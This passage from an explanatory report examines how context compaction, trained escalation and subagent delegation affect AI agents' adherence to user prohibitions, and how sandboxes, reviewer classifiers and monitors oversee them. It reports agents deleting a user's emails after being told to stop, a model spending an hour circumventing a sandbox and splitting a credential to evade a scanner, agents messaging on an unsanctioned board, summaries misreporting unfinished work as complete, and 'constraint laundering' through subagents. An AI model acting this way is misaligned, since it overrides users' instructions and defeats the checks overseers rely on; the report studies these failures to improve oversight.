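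Yue said the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. She inferred that the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and said she might have missed something. Compaction doesn't readily explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since those messages were new.

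Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at an industry congress who said the agent deleted the entire inbox. OpenClaw produces its summaries with a structured prompt, so the incident is not evidence about trained compaction.

Wang and colleagues tested whether Yue's explanation was plausible by giving an agent based on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it received a scripted message such as "continue", and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37 per cent), and in two of the 25 where the instruction survived (8 per cent). Losing the instruction can therefore cause this kind of failure, though the experiment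 can't establish what happened in Yue's inbox.

The message after a compaction can add to the danger. In CompactionRL, the harness sends the model a message to continue "without asking any further questions". That makes sense on a benchmark where nobody can answer, but it would conflict with an instruction to wait for approval.

### What training improved in CompactionRL's summaries

Li and colleagues' appendix on summary quality is the closest published test of whether compaction training makes summaries more faithful. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, CompactionRL raised the average score for preserving requirements from 3.67 to 4.00 out of 5, for describing the current state of the work from 3.28 to 3.53, and for recording past failures from 3.38 to 3.48. The share of scores of 2 or lower fell from 22.2 to 11.9 per cent, so a supervisor would see fewer seriously misleading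 summaries.

These gains do not show that training protects a user's prohibitions. The score for requirements combines task requirements, constraints and acceptance criteria. On SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks, missing a requirement will often make the tests fail, so the outcome reward trains the model to preserve requirements. Li and colleagues did not separately score instructions that the agent could break without losing the reward.

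Some of the weaker summaries also contained a wrong diagnosis of a failed test, and some presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution. Others described the work as complete because tests had passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement. The judge could detect these errors because it had the full record of the run. A supervisor who read only the summary would probably believe the job was finished.

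### Summaries that people cannot read

OpenAI also offers developers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item. OpenAI's *Compaction* says this item carries forward key state and reasoning but is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted item and tells developers to pass it on unchanged.

This design may protect a user's instructions better than an ordinary summary. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation that says the system keeps all user messages word for word. It replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the encrypted item. In OpenAI's example for GPT-6 Astra, the user's request remains readable beside the encrypted text. The compaction guide, however, says only that the new context can include items from the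 old one.

Keeping user messages would not protect a rule that the agent read in a file or received from a tool. In Chen's experiments, compaction raised violations by 33 percentage points when the rule was in a tool's output, but did not raise them when it was in the system message, which the harness preserved. In OpenAI's design, the tool's output would go into the encrypted item, where a supervisor couldn't check whether the rule had been kept.

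The record available to people is also worse than with Composer. A developer can preserve the agent's actions by saving the messages and tool calls before compaction, but nobody outside OpenAI can read what the model carried forward. If the model had misunderstood which files belonged to the user, the mistake would stay hidden until it affected an action.

The encrypted content could still be ordinary text that OpenAI can decrypt. With compaction into vectors, the model stores its context as lists of numbers, so even the developer has no text to read. Cassano and Rush describe this as a research direction and say that current versions are much slower than text summaries.

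People can still test an unreadable context by its effects. Wang and colleagues define a measure called effective retention, based on how often a model obeys an instruction under different conditions:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{comp}} - \bar{c}_{\text{none}}}{\bar{c}_{\text{ub}} - \bar{c}_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{comp}}$ is the compliance rate after compaction, $\bar{c}_{\text{none}}$ the rate when the model never received the instruction, and $\bar{c}_{\text{ub}}$ the rate when the researchers add the instruction after the compacted history. If these rates are 60, 50 and 98 per cent, effective retention is $10/48$, or about 21 per cent. The method doesn't require anyone to read the summary, but someone has to think of the instruction and test it. A supervisor who read Composer's note about vm.js could learn of a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

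### Keeping instructions outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to pin instructions, which means storing them outside the summary and adding them back after every compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. Three of the models still completed 99 per cent of permitted actions with pinned rules, so pinning did not make them refuse everything.

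Someone or something must first identify which instructions to pin. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. The list preserved 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions, and adding it to the compacted context raised compliance to between 93 and 96 per cent. Asking the summariser to pay special attention to constraints preserved under 40 per cent of them in the chat histories.

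The small model reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a company document. A list also needs updating, since an instruction to wait for approval no longer applies once the user has approved. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes storing safety constraints and retrieving those that apply when a task resumes. But the retrieval step can pick the wrong part of the conversation, and a later check can't verify a constraint that the retrieval step missed.

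An agent may not follow an instruction even when it is still in the context. When Wang and colleagues repeated Yue's instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) finds that, even without compaction, prohibitions can lose their effect by the eleventh turn of a conversation, while instructions to do something persist. A very long context window would therefore not solve the problem by itself. Chen also found that a recent message falsely claiming an operator's authority could override pinned rules in 17 per cent of runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override only reduced this to 10 per cent.

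### Full logs and rewards for faithful summaries

Full logs help people reconstruct what an agent did, but they are less useful to the agent. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores, and on a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. If compaction drops a prohibition, the agent has no particular reason to search the file for it. A complete log may also contain passwords and private data. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces the Hermes agent's summary prompt, which includes an instruction to remove passwords and other credentials. That instruction covers only the summary, so developers who also keep the raw history have to restrict access to it.

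Training could reward faithful summaries directly. RECAP, for example, lowers the reward for a summary if the model's later behaviour differs from what it would have been with the full history. This would penalise a summary for omitting a prohibition only if the agent later came close to breaking it, because otherwise the agent would behave the same with or without the prohibition.

As in training a model to ask for permission, developers would therefore have to penalise violations separately, on tasks where breaking the rule is tempting:

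$$R' = R - \lambda V$$

$V$ is 1 if the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, in the earlier failing-build example, the agent changes the server settings in 40 per cent of attempts when the summary omits the instruction, but never when the summary includes it. With $\lambda = 1$, the average reward is $0.70 - 0.40 = 0.30$ without the instruction and 0.50 with it, so training now favours keeping the instruction. Simulated workplaces like those of Ying and colleagues could supply the penalty, because their code records unauthorised actions automatically.

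None of these studies compares how many prohibitions survive compaction before and after training, with or without such a penalty. A model trained this way might learn to preserve only the kinds of rules that appeared in its training, so a company with unusual rules would still have good reason to pin them.

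## What learned delegation and escalation do to permissions, monitoring and testing

A pinned instruction works only if the model follows it, so it is weaker than a limit in code. Letting an agent decide when to ask a person and what to hand to other agents has the same weakness. An engineer can read a coded rule such as "ask before deleting anything outside the project folder", test it case by case and change it for every user the same day. A learned habit of asking before risky deletions can't be read from code, so testers have to run the model many times to estimate how often it asks, and start again when the developer releases a new model.

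### Rules and tendencies

Suppose an agent asks before 99 per cent of risky actions. If its failures are independent, the chance that it skips at least one question in 100 such actions is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Failures to ask probably cluster. An agent might always ask before deleting files but rarely before changing cloud settings. Most jobs would then have no missed questions and a few would have many, though the average could still be one in 100. A tester who tried only file deletions would find no failures.

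OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI deliberately trained a model to show restraint. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user therefore made conflicting edits, and the model earned reward for leaving them alone. On a test of avoiding destructive actions, the new model scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. The models differ in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole gain. Even on difficult cases, a score of 0.75 is too low for trained restraint to replace file permissions.

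A safeguard that exists only as a model's tendency can also disappear in a later model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for very long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around the sandbox to publish results that it had been told to post only on Slack.

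Models follow rules much better when a prompt states them clearly. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether ten models know when to act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. With explicit rules, their balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible answers) was between 97.3 and 100 per cent. The problems arose when the user left the agent's authority unclear, which the paper describes as the usual situation.

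A rule in a prompt is still advice to the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a long-standing computer security standard, which requires that a program cannot bypass or tamper with a check and that engineers can verify it. Rules in prompts meet none of these conditions, and coded checks can fail them too. In the paper's experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, an agent could write to a file through the shell after the file tool had refused, because the check was built into that one tool. But engineers can find such a gap by reading the code, and once they close it, it stays closed whichever model they use.

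Developers seem to be making more of their policies explicit in settings. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that rules on behaviour were moving from prompt text to configuration.

### What judgement adds

The case for learned judgement is that nobody can list every harmful action in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A rule blocking that site would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped developers from sharing harmless code there. Whether such an action is acceptable depends on what the file contains, who can see the destination and what the user wanted, and a model can take all of this into account.

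A model with good judgement can also ask people fewer needless questions. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command or use a tool, but reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans. The figures suggest that asking users about the direction of the work is more useful than asking them about each command. They don't prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans and commands are different kinds of decision.

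People weaken permission rules that require their approval too often. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Strict rules may therefore protect users less than a fallible model would, if users switch off the rules but leave the model on.

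### Approval by a second model

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a compromise in which a second model reviews risky actions instead of the user. OpenAI's Codex agent works inside a sandbox and needs approval for any action that crosses the sandbox's boundary, such as a blocked network request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a separate Codex agent judges these approval requests based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely harm.

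In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. The agent finds a safer way after four of the seven refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720 requests.

This arrangement makes an agent's failure to request approval much less dangerous, because the sandbox still blocks the action. The reviewer's judgement matters only at the sandbox boundary, where the system "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", as Trębacz and colleagues put it. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent had gone too far. It does not examine actions inside the sandbox, and a model that hid its intentions could write a request that looked harmless. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the feature is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

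Claude Code's auto mode relies more on the second model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, including running shell commands and launching subagents, go to a classifier for review. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead it to approve an action. Codex's reviewer does receive the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning.

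When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness escalates to the user. A coded rule triggers this escalation, so a person hears about the problem even if the model would have kept trying.

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

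Even so, a second check helps a great deal. Suppose the agent from the earlier example skips the question before 1 per cent of risky actions, and the classifier misses 17 per cent of those. If the failures are independent from one action to the next, the chance that at least one of 100 risky actions goes through unapproved falls from 63 per cent to

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.17)^{100} \approx 0.16$$

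An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. A higher rate is unsurprising, because the test requests were deliberately ambiguous about how far the agent could go. But the evaluation attributes many of the misses to file edits, which the classifier never received. A better classifier would not fix these, because the harness's rules exempt edits inside the project from review.

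In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users and published a comparison with human review. A research firm showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier refused 937 (89 per cent). Among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, about 5 per cent refused.

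That is strong evidence against relying on people to approve long series of commands, but weaker evidence about careful developers, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic ran the comparison to support a change to its product, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What reaches a subagent

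When an orchestrator delegates a task, it writes the subagent's instructions, but the harness sets the subagent's permissions. In experiments by Li, Huang and colleagues on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, subagents inherited their parent's permissions. This means they are bound by the parent's limits, but also get permissions they don't need. For example, a subagent that only has to find a function's definition can delete files if its parent can.

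A safer design would restrict each subagent to the permissions that its job requires:

$$P_{\text{subagent}} = P_{\text{parent}} \cap N$$

$P$ is the set of permitted actions, and $N$ is the set the assignment needs. If the orchestrator chooses $N$, its learned judgement again affects permissions, but a bad choice can never give the subagent permissions that the parent lacks.

An orchestrator can get around its prohibitions by delegating if the agents it delegates to don't inherit them. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, calls this "constraint laundering". For example, an orchestrator that may not send external email could ask an agent without that restriction to send it. This could happen without any intention to evade the rule if training had taught the orchestrator to choose whichever agent gets the job done.

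Many restrictions exist only as text, such as "show me the draft before you change the website". In an example harness prompt from *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, subagents inherit tools and permissions by default, but the orchestrator has to write each one a self-contained prompt. If the orchestrator leaves out the user's request to see the draft, the subagent doesn't receive that instruction.

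Orchestrators sometimes leave out details that matter. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build other agents, the coding subagent starts each assignment with a new conversation. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent), the orchestrator had a detail that the finished program needed, such as a field name, but never passed it on. Among the builds for reviewing regulatory compliance, those with such an omission averaged 0.18, and the rest averaged 0.44. The true omission rate is probably higher, because when a detail arrived after the subagent had written its code, the benchmark counted this as the subagent's mistake.

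The orchestrator needed to pass on those details to succeed. As with summaries, an outcome reward often gives it even less reason to pass on a prohibition. There seems to be no comparable count of how often prohibitions fail to reach subagents.

Delegation also obscures who authorised a task. The subagent sees the orchestrator's message in place of the user's, so even work the user never wanted looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check an assignment before the subagent receives it, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said and block it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks the subagent's whole history of actions in case something the subagent read hijacked it, but by then the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

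A subagent's report can leave out warnings and refusals. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an orchestrator that sent a subagent to the World Bank's website for figures on economic growth. The site's policy on robots blocked the subagent, but it did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. The result was wasted effort. If a report left out a refused permission, the person in charge might never learn that an agent had repeatedly tried to do something forbidden.

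In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), subagents read stored information that included a sign that a claim was unreliable. When the subagent was a weaker model than the orchestrator, its summary kept that sign in only 96 of 180 cases, and the orchestrator adopted the claim 75 times. When the subagent and orchestrator were the same strong model, the error rate matched that of the strong model working alone. The weaker subagent therefore seems to be the main cause of the errors, rather than delegation itself, though the experiment didn't control what each summary included.

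The orchestrator in Claude Code also used tools less after delegating. In one comparison, it used them in an average of 3.2 turns, compared with 6.3 when it read the material itself. Delegation is meant to save the orchestrator work, but it may also lead the orchestrator to do less checking.

### Following work across many agents

Subagents can break a rule together even if each does something harmless. Suppose a company forbids an agent to compile profiles of its customers. An orchestrator could ask one subagent for names and addresses, another for purchases and a third for complaints, all listed by customer number, and then join the lists. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that a monitor that follows each subagent separately would miss this, and that the best place to look is the orchestrator's record, because it contains every assignment. The argument is sound,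 but the paper does not measure how much better a monitor that reads this record would do.

It also assumes that agents communicate only through the orchestrator. In July 2026, during the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board within a week. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed on parts of the work. No harness had set up this division of labour, so no orchestrator's record would have covered it. METR does not name training in delegation as a cause in its main findings.

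The volume alone makes oversight difficult. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of 70,000 items would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and also had around 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". People who supervise large groups of agents will also depend on other models to select what they read, and those models make mistakes too.

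Long runs by a single agent pose a milder version of this problem. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) finds that signals from individual steps do not show whether a run still matches the task the user authorised. OpenAI had a similar experience with its long-running internal model. When the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, a scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at runtime so that the scanner would never detect the whole credential, and each of these steps could look acceptable by itself.

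OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the sequence appears to get around a user's instruction or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Involving a person therefore no longer depends only on the agent doing the work. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and reports, without giving figures, that this kept it aligned for longer.

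OpenAI tested the monitor and the other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. That judgement is open to question, because one missed command would have tried to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and says it saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

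A monitor that pauses a session needs a reliable way to stop the work. Li, Huang and colleagues found that a coding agent can report a background task as stopped while the process keeps running, because the task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the process. With many subagents, a user who presses stop could easily leave some of the work running.

### Testing with compaction and subagents switched on

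Trained delegation and compaction also change what a safety test measures. Many tests check whether a model could do something dangerous, so testers need to see it at its best. If they switch off compaction or subagents that the model has learned to use, they may underestimate it, as someone might underestimate GPT-6 Astra from its ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness.

Four groups of testers used compaction to different degrees when they tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first OpenAI model trained to work through compaction. The table summarises OpenAI's system card.

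| Tester | Use of compaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 10 context windows in cybersecurity tests | Better than its earlier models |
| Irregular, a security firm | Not fully used, for lack of time | Similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse in cybersecurity |
| METR | Available, but possibly not fully used | Could complete tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes half the time |
| Apollo Research, which tests for deception | Repeated the longer tests with it on | Slightly better overall, worse in some settings |

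OpenAI found large improvements when it ran its own cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and attributes them mainly to the model's ability to continue across several context windows. But on Irregular's medium-difficulty challenges, the model solved 9 of 17 and GPT-5 solved 11. Someone with only Irregular's results would have concluded that the new model was no more dangerous than GPT-5.

But the two groups used different challenges, so compaction may not explain the disagreement. METR tried a harness with compaction and, in the time available, did not find it significantly better than its usual one. Apollo made the most direct comparison by running the same tests with and without compaction, and found a small and inconsistent gain. Compaction can help only if a task is long enough to fill the context window, so its effect should vary a lot between tests.

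OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" level of cyber capability. They also recommended continuing to make sure that outside testers can bring out a model's full abilities. Irregular had the compaction harness but not enough time to learn it. A developer that trains a model to use a particular kind of compaction should therefore give testers both the harness and the time to learn it.

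The card reports no tests with subagents, but later research suggests that subagents matter too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had six models review large amounts of material in 1,200 runs. The instructions required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. With subagents, every model covered more of the material and reported more of the items the researchers were looking for. A test that allowed only one agent would have underestimated how thoroughly each model could search, which matters if the fear is that a model could search for security flaws.

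Tests of a model's restraint need to include long sessions, context summaries and subagents. An agent that always asks for permission in a short conversation may stop asking once a summary omits the instruction to ask, or may assign the action to a subagent that never received that instruction. OpenAI's standard evaluations missed the failures of its long-running model, and the company found them only by letting staff use the model under supervision.

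Compaction, subagents and a reviewing model can each be on or off, so testing every combination means testing eight conditions. To rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent in every condition, a tester would need 300 trials of each, or 2,400 runs in total, and would have to repeat them for the next model. Testers who cannot afford this could start with the configuration that customers will use, then switch off the reviewing model to find out how much of the safety depends on it.
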